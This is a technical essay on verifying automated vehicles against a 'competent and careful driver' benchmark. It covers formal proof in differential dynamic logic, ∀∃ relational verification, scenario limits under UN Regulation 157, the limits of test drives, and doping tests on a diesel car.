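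In that case study, both accelerations are constant. The claim is that a car with the greater acceleration, and at least as much speed at the start, is at least as fast at every position. The obvious invariant, v₁ − v₂ ≥ 0, is hard to use because its rate of change is a₁ − a₂v₁/v₂, which isn't clearly positive. A computer search found a different one, in which u₁ and u₂ are the initial speeds:

a₁(v₂² − u₂²) − a₂(v₁² − u₁²) = 0.

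Kolčák and colleagues had no intuitive explanation for it, but a simple one follows from the textbook formula v² − u² = 2ax. The formula holds for both cars after a distance x, so both terms equal 2a₁a₂x.

The second case study shows the advantage of the method more clearly. Two objects move through different fluids. The first object's speed, v₁, falls at the rate v₁², and the second's, v₂, falls at the rate v₂. At the start, v₁ is at least as large as v₂ and neither is above 1. The solutions contain logarithms and exponentials, so quantifier elimination does not help. After synchronisation by position, the second speed falls at the rate v₂(v₁/v₂) = v₁. The difference v₁ − v₂ therefore changes at the rate v₁ − v₁², which is never negative while v₁ is between 0 and 1, so the first object is at least as fast as the second at every position.

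In the third, a car accelerates at rate *a* until it reaches a certain speed, then at a lower rate. A simpler model of the car keeps accelerating at *a*. The goal is to prove that the simpler model is at least as fast at every position, so that engineers can use it as a safe upper bound on the car's speed. The proof uses the rule twice, once for each mode of the engine.

The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round. Suppose the real car and the simpler model both start at 10 m/s, a is 3 m/s², and the real car's acceleration drops to 1 m/s² once it reaches 20 m/s. After 100 m, the real car is travelling at 22.4 m/s and the simpler model at 26.5 m/s. The inequality probably comes from the first case study, where the *first* car has the greater acceleration.

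All three results are ∀∀ statements that compare one concrete motion with another. The rule has no step for finding a suitable run of the second system, so it suits the strict reading, or a reference driver with a single response. It can also compare impact speeds, because two cars that hit the same obstacle at different times both do so at a gap of zero.

### Checking only the extreme case

Kolčák and colleagues are particularly interested in *monotonicity*, which here means that increasing some parameter always makes a system less safe. Once engineers have proved this, they only need to show that the system is safe at the parameter's largest value.

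Monotonicity can also remove the ∃ from the lenient reading. Suppose a ∀∀ proof shows that whenever a driver crashes, any driver who responds later in the same scenario crashes too. Then the slowest driver crashes in every scenario where any driver does, so the lenient reading holds exactly when the vehicle avoids every collision the slowest driver avoids. For the strict reading, the comparison is with the fastest driver. In the braking example, monotonicity is obvious from the formula. If the equations have no polynomial solution, time stretching may still prove it.

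But responding later is sometimes better. In the mirror example, early braking made the other driver carry on, so the quicker follower crashed from 26 m and the slower ones didn't. Steering adds a different problem, since swerving left may be worse in one scenario and swerving right in another. One therefore has to prove monotonicity separately for each type of scenario, and in some types it is false.

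### Proofs that one program can match another

*Differential refinement logic* extends dL with formulas of the form α ≤ β. Such a formula is a ∀∃ statement, meaning that for every run of α, some run of β starts and ends in the same states.

As with refinement of software, A ≤ R asks for too close a match, so one has to discard the irrelevant details. Let both programs use the same variables, and let *forget* assign an arbitrary value to every variable they change. The lenient reading is then

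(A; ?(d < 0); forget) ≤ (R; ?(d < 0); forget).

If the vehicle can't crash, the left side has no runs, so the formula is true. If the vehicle can crash, the left side can end with any values, and the right side can match them only if the driver can crash too.

Refinement can also carry a proof from one vehicle model to another. If α ≤ β and [β]φ is true, then [α]φ is true. Strauss and Mitsch proved their distance rule for a program that allows any acceleration within certain limits. They then showed that specific controllers refine this program, so the safety proof applies to those controllers too. A proof of the lenient reading carries over in the same way, with φ as the whole comparison with R.

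*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) uses refinement to carry proofs across changes to a model. The prover can automatically handle changes that are valid everywhere, such as removing one option from a choice. If a change is valid only because of what happens earlier in the program, the user may have to prove that the necessary condition holds. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (Prebet and Platzer, 2024) shows that refinement is decidable for a restricted class of hybrid programs.

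The 2026 paper also warns that a harmless-looking addition can change a model completely. Suppose an engineer adds ?(x = 0); x := 1 to a program that doesn't otherwise use x. If x starts at zero, the test passes the first time. Inside a loop, however, it fails on the second pass because x is now 1, so the model loses every run with more than one pass. A dangerous vehicle might then appear safe because the model no longer contains the runs in which it crashes.

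Some program logics are designed to prove ∀∃ relations between ordinary programs, which have no differential equations. These logics build on Hoare logic, where {P} c {Q} means that if P is true before the program c runs, Q is true afterwards. The ∀∃ version means that for every run of one program, there is a run of another such that Q relates their final states.

Wu, Wu and Cao (2025), in *Encode the ∀∃ Relational Hoare Logic into Standard Hoare Logic*, reduce this to ordinary Hoare logic. Their statements about the first program include a record of what the second program still has to do. At any point in the proof, the user may advance the second program, choosing whichever of its options helps. They used the proof assistant Coq to check the theory and several examples, including merge sort and a text-search algorithm.

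*Forall-Exists Relational Verification by Filtering to Forall-Forall* instead describes a method that turns a ∀∃ problem into a ∀∀ problem, which existing tools can handle. Applied to the braking example, the method would let the driver's response time be anything from 0.7 to 1.5 seconds, then keep only the runs in which it is 1.5. Filtering for a response time of 2 seconds would leave no runs, and the proof would succeed for any vehicle, so the method checks that some permitted value passes the filter. It also checks that the second program doesn't run forever when the first one stops.

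The researchers verified 53 examples with a prototype. Many are only about ten lines long, and the more complex ones are around 40. Most took seconds to verify, but one took nearly 55 minutes. The user has to specify how the steps of the two programs line up, and supply the loop invariants, the filters and a reason why each loop ends. One example needed 42 such annotations.

According to *Hyper Separation Logic (extended version)* (2026), only one program logic, Hyper Hoare Logic, can handle any sequence of ∀ and ∃. The comparative requirement doesn't need this, since its quantifiers alternate only once. A more relevant limitation is that existing ∀∃ program logics relate only the states before and after the programs run (*Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness*, 2025). The other car's path then has to be included in the starting state, as in dL.

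### What better proof search can change

Finding invariants and witnesses used to require an expert, but AI can increasingly do it. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. The language model proposes a proof, KeYmaera X tries it, and the model summarises what went wrong before trying again. They tested this on five difficult problems, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. KeYmaera X solved none of them with its existing automation, but solved all five with GPT-5, within a budget of $24 each. The cooling system had taken a human expert three days, whereas the AI system found a proof in under an hour for about $7.

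One of the five shows what finding a witness involves. A forest department must keep the numbers of a predator and its prey above certain minimums, but it can add animals only at unpredictable intervals, which may be arbitrarily long. In the AI system's proof, the department adds just enough of each to reach the point where births and deaths balance. The populations then stay constant, however long the next interval is. The system found both this witness and the loop invariant, and wrote a 49-line proof.

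None of the five problems compares two systems, but a proof of [A](coll_A → ⟨R⟩ coll_R) needs the same ingredients. A wrong suggestion from the AI wastes time but shouldn't produce a false theorem, because KeYmaera X checks every step. KeYmaera X is designed so that only a small part of it has to be correct, an aim that *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016) describes.

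AI provers have become much stronger since GPT-5. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and a human proof emerged while mathematicians were still checking the AI's. Finding an invariant for a braking car probably won't remain the main obstacle for long.

### What it cannot change

Brieger, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Complete Dynamic Logic of Communicating Hybrid Programs* that hybrid systems aren't even semidecidable, which means that no algorithm can confirm every true claim about them, even with unlimited time. The rules of dL are relatively complete, meaning that they would be enough to prove every true dL formula if one could look up all the true facts about differential equations. Better search can't supply all those facts, so failing to find a proof doesn't show that the vehicle breaches the requirement.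 This is probably the least troublesome limit for ordinary braking manoeuvres, since their equations are fairly simple.

Learned controllers are a bigger problem. A proof about A needs a mathematical model of the vehicle, which is hard to write for an automated vehicle. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, call this the modelling problem. They leave the complex controller as a black box and add a simple one that takes over when the situation becomes critical. The proof then covers the simple controller and the rule for switching to it. Selvaraj and colleagues similarly let the main controller request any acceleration within fixed limits, and prove that a separate safety controller corrects unsafe requests. Their proof is valid even if the main controller is a neural network.

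The safety controller still needs the gap and the speeds as inputs. If a neural network estimates these from camera images, the proof has to assume that the estimates are accurate enough. A full proof would need a model of every image that every traffic situation can produce, and nobody knows how to write such a model.

Strauss and Mitsch use *monitors* to check during a drive whether the vehicle still behaves like its model. A monitor takes two successive measurements and checks whether any run of the model leads from the first to the second. Suppose the vehicle in the braking example is braking and its closing speed falls from 12 to 11.6 metres per second in a tenth of a second. It is decelerating at 4 m/s², but the model always brakes at 6 m/s², so the proof no longer applies to this drive. The monitor can detect this mismatch on a slippery road, but the vehicle may already be too close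 to stop by then.

The reference driver can cause the same difficulty. Waymo's ReD model is computer code with random draws. In principle, someone could translate the code into a logic, but a proof of the lenient reading would have to identify, for every scenario where the vehicle crashes, draws that make the reference driver crash too. Running the code is much easier, but a simulated crash from a gap of 26 m proves only that such draws exist for that scenario, not for a gap of 26.1 m.

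Under the lenient reading, a proof can replace the code with a simpler driver model if that model crashes only in situations where the original does. Proving this still requires reasoning about the original code.

If the reference driver exists only as data, such as the 38 recorded cut-ins that Olleja and colleagues used, there is no program R to put into the formula. Researchers can fit a model to the recordings and prove that a vehicle avoids every collision the model avoids. But no proof about the model can establish whether it drives like a competent and careful human, because that is an empirical question.

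## What can be proved when the set of scenarios has no limit?

A proof that a vehicle meets the comparative requirement has to cover every scenario in its scope, and that scope can be unlimited in several ways. The gap in a cut-in can take infinitely many values. The number of other cars on the motorway and the length of the drive have no upper limit. Things also happen on an open road that nobody thought to put in the model, such as a mattress sliding off a trailer.

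A proof can cover infinitely many gaps at once, as the algebra for the braking example did, because a short formula such as d > 0 describes them all. *Hyperproperty Verification as CHC Satisfiability* automates this kind of reasoning for some ∀∃ requirements on systems with infinitely many states. Its method translates the requirement into logical implications with blanks in them. The blanks stand for a rule for choosing the matching run, a way to line up the steps of the two runs, and an invariant that relates them. A solver finds all three together.

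A drive of unlimited length is also manageable, because a loop invariant that every control decision preserves will hold after any number of them. Adding cars is harder, because each brings its own position, speed and choices, and a proof about five cars has no variables for a sixth. Covering any number of cars requires proving a family of claims, one for each number, which computer scientists call *parameterized verification*.

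### Any number of road users

A program may be able to check each claim in such a family individually but unable to check whether all of them are true. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that the problem is undecidable in general. The usual argument again involves a simple computer with two counters. A group of n identical processes, each with a few states, can jointly store numbers up to about n, so it can imitate the computer until a counter grows too large. If the computer halts, its counters never exceeded some largest value, so a big enough group can imitate the whole computation. The claim "no group of any size reaches the halting state" is therefore true exactly when the computer runs forever.

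Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) note in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* that the problem is undecidable even for very simple processes that pass a one-bit token around a one-way ring.

If the token carries no message and the processes can't control where it goes, there is often a *cut-off*, a size c such that if a property holds for every system of up to c processes, it holds for systems of every size. For a property that mentions k processes at a time, Aminof and colleagues give a cut-off of 2k for rings, and of k + 1 for networks in which every process is connected to every other. So to show that no two processes in a ring ever use a shared printer at once, it is enough to check rings of up to four processes. For certain rings and properties that mention one process at a time, *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) reports a cut-off of two. These properties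 can't use the operator X ("at the next step"), which could be used to count how long the token takes to go round.

Small changes to the model can remove a cut-off. If the processes can choose both where they send the token and where they receive it from, the problem becomes undecidable even for two-way rings and properties of a single process. Eichler and Jacobs (2026), in *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms*, also extended a well-studied model of voting algorithms with steps that all participants take together. They found that this makes it undecidable in general whether the system can reach a given state, though their method still gives a definite answer when the number of such steps has a known limit.

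An engineer who has checked a vehicle among two or three other cars can't assume that the result holds among twenty. Extending the result requires an argument about the particular model.

### A proof for a whole motorway

Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, found such an argument for cars that control their distance to the car ahead. They started with two cars. The leader may accelerate at up to A, brake at up to B, and change its mind at any moment. The follower can always brake at b or harder, where b is at most B, and it gets new information at least every ε seconds. With positions x and speeds v, the follower is *safely behind* the leader if it is behind it and

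x_f + v_f²/(2b) < x_l + v_l²/(2B).

This is essentially the invariant in Strauss and Mitsch's distance rule, which compares the follower's weakest braking with the leader's hardest.

The controller has to look one step further ahead, because the follower might accelerate for ε seconds before it learns that the leader is braking. It may therefore do something other than brake or stand still only if the gap exceeds

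v_f²/(2b) − v_l²/(2B) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f).

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, b is 6 m/s², B is 8 m/s², A is 2 m/s² and ε is half a second. The first two terms come to 18.75 m and the last to about 20.3 m. The follower must brake whenever the gap is 39 m or less.

The two-car proof extends to any number of cars in a lane, if each has this controller. The proof already allows the leader to do anything its engine and brakes permit, which includes any reaction to the cars ahead of it. If each car is safely behind the next, it is also safely behind every car further ahead. Car 1 can stop short of where car 2 would stop under its hardest braking, and car 2, even under its weakest braking, can stop short of where car 3 would stop under its hardest. Car 1 is therefore safely behind car 3, and the same reasoning applies to the fourth car and beyond.

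For roads with several lanes, Loos and colleagues treat a lane change as a car appearing in the new lane and later disappearing from the old one, so it counts as being in both while it moves across. A car may appear in a lane only if it is safely behind the car in front and the car behind is safely behind it. Under these rules, they used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that no cars collide, for any number of cars and lanes.

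The theorem has many assumptions:

- All the cars run this type of controller and start at safe distances.
- Each car knows which car is directly ahead, and its information is accurate.
- The lanes are straight.
- Accelerations take effect instantly.

Loos and colleagues left inaccurate sensors and curved lanes for future work. A follow-up paper, *Efficiency analysis of formally verified adaptive cruise controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013), looked at wireless updates that may not arrive. Allowing more time between updates makes it more likely that one arrives within the limit, but lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime.

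The rule for lane changes is the most important assumption here. With the numbers above, a car travelling at 20 m/s may move in front of one travelling at 30 m/s only if the gap is more than 50 m, so the cut-ins from 18 and 22 m that separated good performance from bad under Regulation 157 can't happen in this model. The proof also assumes a limit on how suddenly the leader can stop. If the leader hits a stationary lorry, it stops almost at once. The follower needs 75 m to brake from 30 m/s, but the controller may have let it come within 40 m.

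### From one car's safety to a comparison

A vehicle that never collides meets the comparative requirement, whoever the reference driver is. The cruise-control theorem therefore implies the requirement, but only in traffic where everyone else follows the rules. When other people make mistakes and the vehicle sometimes crashes, we must also work out what the reference driver would have done among the same road users, and the argument from two cars to many can then fail.

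The braking example with a closing speed of 15 m/s can be extended by adding a third car behind the vehicle, travelling at the same speed. The third car's driver starts braking one second after the vehicle does, at 6 m/s². Relative to the car that cut in, the third car covers 15 m before it brakes and 18.75 m while braking, or 33.75 m in total. It avoids a collision if its gap to the vehicle is at least this total minus the distance the vehicle covers while braking.

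| Car in the middle | Braking | Gap it needs ahead | Gap the third car needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference driver | 7.5 m/s² | 25.5 to 37.5 m | 18.75 m |
| Example vehicle | 6 m/s² | 26.25 m | 15 m |
| Vehicle with stronger brakes | 9 m/s² | 20 m | 21.25 m |

In the 26 m cut-in, the example vehicle breached the strict reading because the fastest reference driver avoided the crash. If the third car follows at 17 m, it hits that driver from behind. Every run of the reference driver then includes a collision, so the vehicle's crash is no longer a breach.

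A vehicle with stronger brakes needs less room than any reference driver in every two-car cut-in. A proof for two cars would therefore miss the collisions it can have when a third car follows. If the other car cuts in at 40 m and the third car follows at 20 m, the third car hits this vehicle but would never have hit the reference driver, so the vehicle fails both the strict and the lenient reading.

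A regulator could count only collisions with the car ahead. If that car also ignores everything behind it, the rest of the traffic matters only through the lead car's path, and a two-car proof that covers every path the lead car could take holds for any number of cars. Brieger and colleagues give a similar general rule for hybrid programs that run in parallel. A claim about every run of one program stays true when a second program is added, provided the second has no influence on the claim. The other driver who looked in the mirror doesn't meet this condition, because that driver's path depended on whether the car behind was braking.

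Another result, about comparisons in general, comes from *Temporal Hyperproperties for Population Protocols* (Waldburger, Weil-Kennedy and colleagues, 2024), which studies crowds of identical agents that have finitely many states and interact in pairs. For properties of the steps in one run, a program can decide whether every fair run of every crowd has the property, although this can take an astronomical amount of time. But the following comparison between runs is undecidable: if a run eventually takes only step a, some run from the same start eventually takes only step b. If a means "the vehicle remains crashed" and b means "the reference driver remains crashed", this comparison is the lenient reading with a shared start.

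The proof uses the crowd of agents to encode polynomials. The numbers of agents in the various starting states represent whole numbers x₁, x₂, … and a further number y. A leader agent chooses between two halves of the protocol, much as a run of the joined system belongs either to the vehicle or to the reference driver. With enough spare agents, the first half can reach its goal exactly when y is at most P₁(x₁, x₂, …), and the second exactly when y is at most P₂(x₁, x₂, …). The comparison is therefore true exactly when P₁ never exceeds P₂. For example, 2x₁x₂ never exceeds x₁² + x₂², because the difference is a square, but no program can decide the question for every pair of polynomials.

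In a simpler class of crowds, an agent changes state only by observing another, much as drivers mostly watch each other. For this class, the comparison is decidable if the formula combines separate statements about each run and doesn't use X. The lenient reading with only a shared start has this form. A version that compares the scenario inputs of both runs at every step does not have it, and Waldburger and colleagues show that the problem is undecidable again for such formulas. These results don't rule out a proof for a particular kind of traffic, because the agents have no positions or speeds. But a method for proving one car safe in traffic of any size may not extend to comparing two.

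### A theorem covers only the scenarios it describes

The number of cars can be written as n, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a road, so "for every scenario" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a class of scenarios. Regulation 157 gives three classes: the cut-in, the cut-out and braking by the car ahead. Even within these classes, who crashes can depend on the parameters chosen.

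de Gelder and Op den Camp measured this in their study of German motorway traffic. From almost 110,000 recorded drives, they selected 362 cut-ins by slower cars, 819 cut-outs that revealed a slower car, and 482 cases in which the car ahead braked harder than 2 m/s². They simulated each one ten times, with the simulated driver starting between 2 and 0.2 seconds behind. The table shows how many simulations of the recorded scenarios ended in a collision.

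| Driver model | Cut-ins (3,620 runs) | Cut-outs (8,190 runs) | Braking ahead (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157's time-to-collision rule | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Performance model 1 | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy safety model (the basis of Performance model 2) | 387 | 23 | 15 |

When the car ahead brakes, the first two models brake too late because they don't account for its deceleration. If Performance model 1 is the reference driver, the requirement allows the vehicle to crash in 1,303 of these 4,820 runs, compared with 15 if the fuzzy safety model is the reference driver.

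The researchers then replaced each recorded scenario with simplified versions and checked whether the driver's result, pass or fail, stayed the same. They used three criteria: no collision, a time to collision that stays above one second, and a measure of how hard the driver has to brake. They rated each simplification by its F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of recorded failures that the simplified scenarios reproduce with the share of failures in the simplified scenarios that also occur in the recorded ones. If 100 recorded scenarios end in failure, and the simplified versions reproduce 60 of these failures and add 20 false ones, the shares are 60% and 75% and the score is 0.67.

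The regulation's parameters for cut-ins are the two cars' initial speeds and the sideways speed of the car cutting in. Adding that car's average acceleration improved the scores. Treating the lane change as instantaneous usually made them much worse, because the simulated driver had less time to react and failed in scenarios that were harmless in reality.

When the car ahead brakes, the regulation's parameters predicted failures poorly, except where a model failed almost every run. Their errors were mainly missed failures. The regulation describes the braking by the initial speed, the final speed and the average deceleration, which it treats as constant. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for two seconds and then at 2 m/s² for two more. It slows to 10 m/s and covers 68 m. A car that brakes at the average of 5 m/s² for four seconds also slows to 10 m/s but covers 80 m, which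 gives the driver behind an extra 12 m.

In a comparison, the simplification affects both sides. If it hides a crash by the reference driver, the vehicle has to avoid a collision that the driver would have had. If it hides a crash by the vehicle, a breach of the requirement may go unnoticed. A proof doesn't solve this problem, because it can cover all of the infinitely many combinations of initial speed, final speed and average deceleration and still leave out a car that brakes hard first.

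De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require a justification for the choice of parameters that takes into account the system under test, the type of scenario and the criterion. Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data*, also argue that the regulation has too few parameters. They describe a lane change by its state at four moments instead of two, which takes 18 parameters for a cut-in, and their simulated paths followed real ones more closely in time. But with ten values for each parameter, there would be 10¹⁸ cut-ins to test, and quantifier elimination in a symbolic proof would have to handle 18 more variables.

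### Limiting the scenarios by design and by data

Regulators have two ways to limit the scenarios. The first is the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the manufacturer has designed the system to drive, such as certain types of road, weather and times of day. A system designed only for dry motorways doesn't need a proof that covers snow. But the domain doesn't limit everything the system may meet. Regulation 157 covers only roads that bar pedestrians, yet pedestrians sometimes get onto them. The new UN rules don't yet have a standard vocabulary for these domains. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists it among the items that the original versions don't address.

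The other limit is that a collision must be "reasonably foreseeable". de Gelder and Op den Camp turn this into a calculation for each category of scenario, such as cut-ins. They estimate from driving data how often drivers meet the category per hour and how its parameters are distributed. They then choose a range of parameters such that

(encounters per hour) × (share of encounters outside the range) = threshold.

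If drivers meet two cut-ins an hour and the threshold is one encounter per thousand hours, the range may leave out 0.05% of cut-ins. Other researchers include a fixed share, such as 99%, which would leave out one cut-in every 50 hours at two cut-ins an hour.

Many ranges satisfy the equation. A range could leave out the longest gaps, which are harmless, or the shortest, which are dangerous. The authority therefore has to specify which end to leave out, and there is the least data on the shortest gaps.

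Rare categories are harder to handle. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event, and a driver meets each kind once in 100,000 hours. None of them is foreseeable under a threshold of one per thousand hours, but the driver meets one of them every ten hours on average. The method assumes that someone has sorted all possible scenarios into categories, and no amount of data about cut-ins can show that the list of categories is complete.

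Outside the listed categories, there may be no reference driver either. An early text of Regulation 157, available on the legal database Lexploria, requires that in conditions it doesn't specify, the system minimise risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. It refers to the annex for guidance, but the annex models such a driver in only three situations. There is no simulated driver to compare with for a mattress on the road or for the pedestrian on the motorway. The strict reading therefore permits every crash in these cases, while the lenient reading permits none.

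### Does a limit solve the problem?

One might reply that every engineering proof has a stated scope. Nobody expects a bridge designer to prove that the bridge would survive a meteorite strike. A regulator could likewise define a set of scenarios, have the manufacturer prove that the car meets the requirement in all of them, and accept the risk from scenarios outside the set.

This is reasonable, and without some such limit there is nothing definite to prove. A symbolic proof can also omit some of the limits that testing needs. The proof for the braking example holds for every gap, so nobody has to decide which gaps are foreseeable. Instead of listing manoeuvres, a model can let other cars do anything within their physical limits, as Loos and colleagues did with the lead car.

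But if the vehicle fails somewhere outside the limit, the verdict depends on where the limit is. The example vehicle meets the strict reading only at closing speeds up to 12 m/s. Suppose one cut-in in 5,000 is faster than that. On a road with two cut-ins an hour, a driver meets a faster one every 2,500 hours. With a threshold of one per thousand hours, these cut-ins aren't foreseeable, and the vehicle passes. On a busier road with ten cut-ins an hour, a driver meets one every 500 hours, and the same vehicle fails. The theorem about the vehicle holds on both roads. Which side of the threshold a road falls on depends on its traffic, and 2,500 hours of recordings from the quieter road would contain only one such cut-in on average.

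## Can test drives settle what proof cannot?

A test drive uses the car's real cameras, neural networks and brakes, so it needs no mathematical model of the car. But each drive shows only one run in one scenario. What a finite number of drives can establish depends on how the regulator has chosen to interpret the requirement, and on whether the reference driver is a program the authority can run.

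### What finitely many runs can refute

Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who watches a system run and can restart it at any time. At any moment, the observer has seen a finite set of finite traces, some of which may be unfinished, and the system may have many other runs. A requirement is *hypersafety* if every system that violates it can produce a finite set of finite traces that proves the violation, whatever the system does later. It is *hyperliveness* if no such set can prove a violation, because the set can always be extended to meet the requirement.

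The strict reading is hypersafety if every run ends within a fixed time, as in a simulated cut-in. Two traces are enough to refute it: one in which the vehicle crashes from 26 m, and one in which the reference driver avoids the crash in the same scenario. Nothing that happens on later drives can repair the breach. Without a time limit, the reference driver's trace would prove nothing, since a driver who hasn't collided after five seconds might still do so after six. (Some hypersafety requirements need more than two traces. If a system stores a secret in ten pieces and must never output all of them, it may take ten runs to show a breach.)

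Suppose the authority has no driver model and instead sends careful drivers through a 38 m cut-in on a test track, with a foam car as the target. The vehicle crashes, but 200 drivers in a row avoid the crash. The vehicle violated the strict reading as soon as one driver stopped in time. It may still satisfy the lenient reading, because the next driver may respond late and collide, which would excuse the vehicle. The lenient reading is therefore hyperliveness when the reference driver is unknown, meaning that whatever the recordings show, a colliding reference run may still turn up to match each of the vehicle's crashes.

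A limit on overall risk has the same weakness. Clarkson and Schneider classify a limit on a system's mean response time over all executions as hyperliveness, because enough quick responses can always bring the mean down. Similarly, enough uneventful driving could bring down a vehicle's crash rate after any number of crashes.

The table shows what it takes to refute each reading if all runs have a fixed maximum length.

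| Reading | Unknown reference driver | Deterministic program | Program with choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | One crash of the vehicle and one reference run that avoids it | One crash and one simulation that avoids it | One crash and one simulated run that avoids it |
| Lenient | Impossible | One crash and one simulation that avoids it | One crash and a proof that every reference run avoids it |
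| Weak | Impossible, unless the vehicle has only one run per scenario | As for an unknown driver | As for an unknown driver |
| Probabilistic | Impossible with certainty | One crash and one simulation that avoids it | One crash and a proof that every reference run avoids it; otherwise only statistical evidence |

Tests alone can't confirm any of the four readings as long as the gap can take infinitely many values. The example vehicle breaches the strict reading at a closing speed of 12.1 metres per second, but only at gaps between about 18.23 and 18.25 m. An authority that tested every 10 cm from 0 to 100 m would run a thousand cut-ins at that speed and miss the breach, because the vehicle and the fastest reference driver both crash at 18.2 m and both avoid the collision at 18.3 m.

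A test result can apply to other scenarios if their outcomes are known to be related. For example, if engineers had proved that a longer gap never makes this vehicle more likely to crash, a single success at 18.3 m would show that it also avoids a crash at every longer gap at that speed. For a vehicle driven by a neural network, though, engineers usually assume such a relationship without proving it.

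### When the authority can run the reference driver

If the reference driver is a deterministic program, the authority can judge a crash on the test track with one simulation. It records the speeds, the gap and the other car's path, runs the model with them and checks whether the model crashes too. The stunt driver who cuts in doesn't have to hit the planned gap exactly, because the simulation uses the actual gap. Measurement errors still matter in close cases. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, Performance model 1 needs a gap of about 20.97 m to avoid a crash. If the authority can measure the gap only to within 10 cm, a crash from a measured 21 m may or may not be a breach.

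A program with choices is just as easy to use under the strict reading. The authority runs it repeatedly, and a single run that avoids the collision proves the breach. If no run avoids it, the authority still doesn't know whether the car breached the requirement.

Under the lenient reading, the authority can fail a vehicle for a crash only by showing that no reference driver would have collided, and repeated simulation can mislead it. The vehicle with the 1.25-second response time just meets the lenient reading, because at 15 metres per second it needs the same 37.5 m as the slowest reference driver. Suppose it crashes from 37.49 m, and the authority simulates 1,000 reference drivers with random response times between 0.7 and 1.5 seconds. Only drivers who take longer than 1.4993 seconds collide, which is about one in 1,200. There is a 43% chance that all 1,000 avoid the collision, and an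 authority that took this as proof would fail a vehicle that should pass.

A single simulation of the slowest driver would have given the right answer. For a model without an obvious slowest driver, such as Waymo's ReD, someone would have to analyse the code, or at least over-approximate the set of possible runs and show that no run in the larger set collides.

A regulator could also limit the reference driver to a finite set of response times. If these are set in hundredths of a second, there are 81 of them from 0.7 to 1.5 seconds, so 81 simulations are enough to check any crash in a recorded cut-in against the reference driver.

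### Diesel cars as a precedent

Researchers have already tested real cars against a requirement that mixes ∀ and ∃. Millions of diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust less thoroughly at other times. *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017) uses the term *software doping* for hidden functions that favour the manufacturer or another party against the interests of the user or society. Examples include the diesel software and a printer that refuses compatible ink cartridges from other brands.

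In a toy model of an engine, the emission of nitrogen oxides is throttle³/(2 × dose), where the dose is the amount of cleaning fluid. An honest controller sets the dose to throttle², so the emission is half the throttle value. The official test covers throttle values up to 1. A doped controller uses the same dose as the honest one in that range, but above 1 it sets the dose equal to the throttle value. At throttle 1, both controllers emit 0.5. At throttle 2, the honest one emits 1 and the doped one emits 2. Passing the official test therefore doesn't show how a controller behaves at throttle 2, so a definition of doping has to compare behaviour on the test with behaviour near it.

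*Robust cleanness* does this with two tolerances, κ_i for inputs and κ_o for outputs. It applies to any input that has stayed within κ_i of a standard input, such as the speeds in the official test. For each such pair of inputs, it has two conditions:

- For every output the system can produce on the standard input, there is a possible output on the other input within κ_o of it.
- For every output the system can produce on the other input, there is a possible output on the standard input within κ_o of it.

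In the toy model, D'Argenio and colleagues set κ_i to 2 and κ_o to 1. The doped controller's emissions at throttle 1 and throttle 2 differ by 1.5, so it fails. For the honest controller, no difference exceeds 1.

If the system is deterministic, one comparison per pair of inputs is enough. Real engines vary, which is why each condition has a ∀ followed by an ∃. Suppose a car without cheating software emits anything from 100 to 300 milligrams per kilometre, both on and off the official test, and κ_o is 180. A rule that compared every output with every other would fail this car because 100 and 300 differ by more than 180. Under robust cleanness the car passes, since every output on the test has an equal off it, and vice versa.

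Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, explain why such requirements are hard to test. Suppose a system must be *able* to return whatever number is entered, though it may also return others. If there are infinitely many numbers, no tester can enter them all, so testing can't verify the requirement. Testing can't falsify it either, because a system that has returned something else a thousand times may return the right number on the next attempt. The track drivers in the 38 m cut-in posed the same problem.

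Researchers have made such tests useful by adding assumptions. The standard behaviour must be a finite model, which in their experiment is a single recorded run. The tolerances must not contradict each other, as they would if an input were close to two standard inputs whose outputs were too far apart for any output to be near both. Tests have a maximum length, and inputs and outputs come in discrete steps. A program can then calculate at each point which outputs are still acceptable, and the car fails if it produces any other. If the assumptions hold, a fail is conclusive, but even repeated passes don't prove that the car is clean. In particular, testing can't verify the condition that starts from the standard outputs, because a tester would need to see all the car's possible runs at once.

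Biewer and colleagues tried this on a diesel Nissan NV200 Evalia fixed to a rolling test bench. The standard input was the official European cycle of the time, which prescribes a speed for each of 1,180 seconds. They allowed speeds to deviate by up to 15 km/h and emissions by up to 180 mg/km.

| Drive | Nitrogen oxides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official cycle | 180 mg/km | Baseline |
| Harder acceleration at four points (1.5 instead of 0.94 m/s²) | 204 mg/km | Pass |
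| Official cycle plus a wave of up to 5 km/h either way | 584 mg/km | Fail |

The wave more than tripled the emissions, although the car's speed always stayed within 14 km/h of its speed on the official cycle. The program evaluated the car's actual speeds, not the prescribed ones, much as an authority could judge a cut-in by the actual gap.

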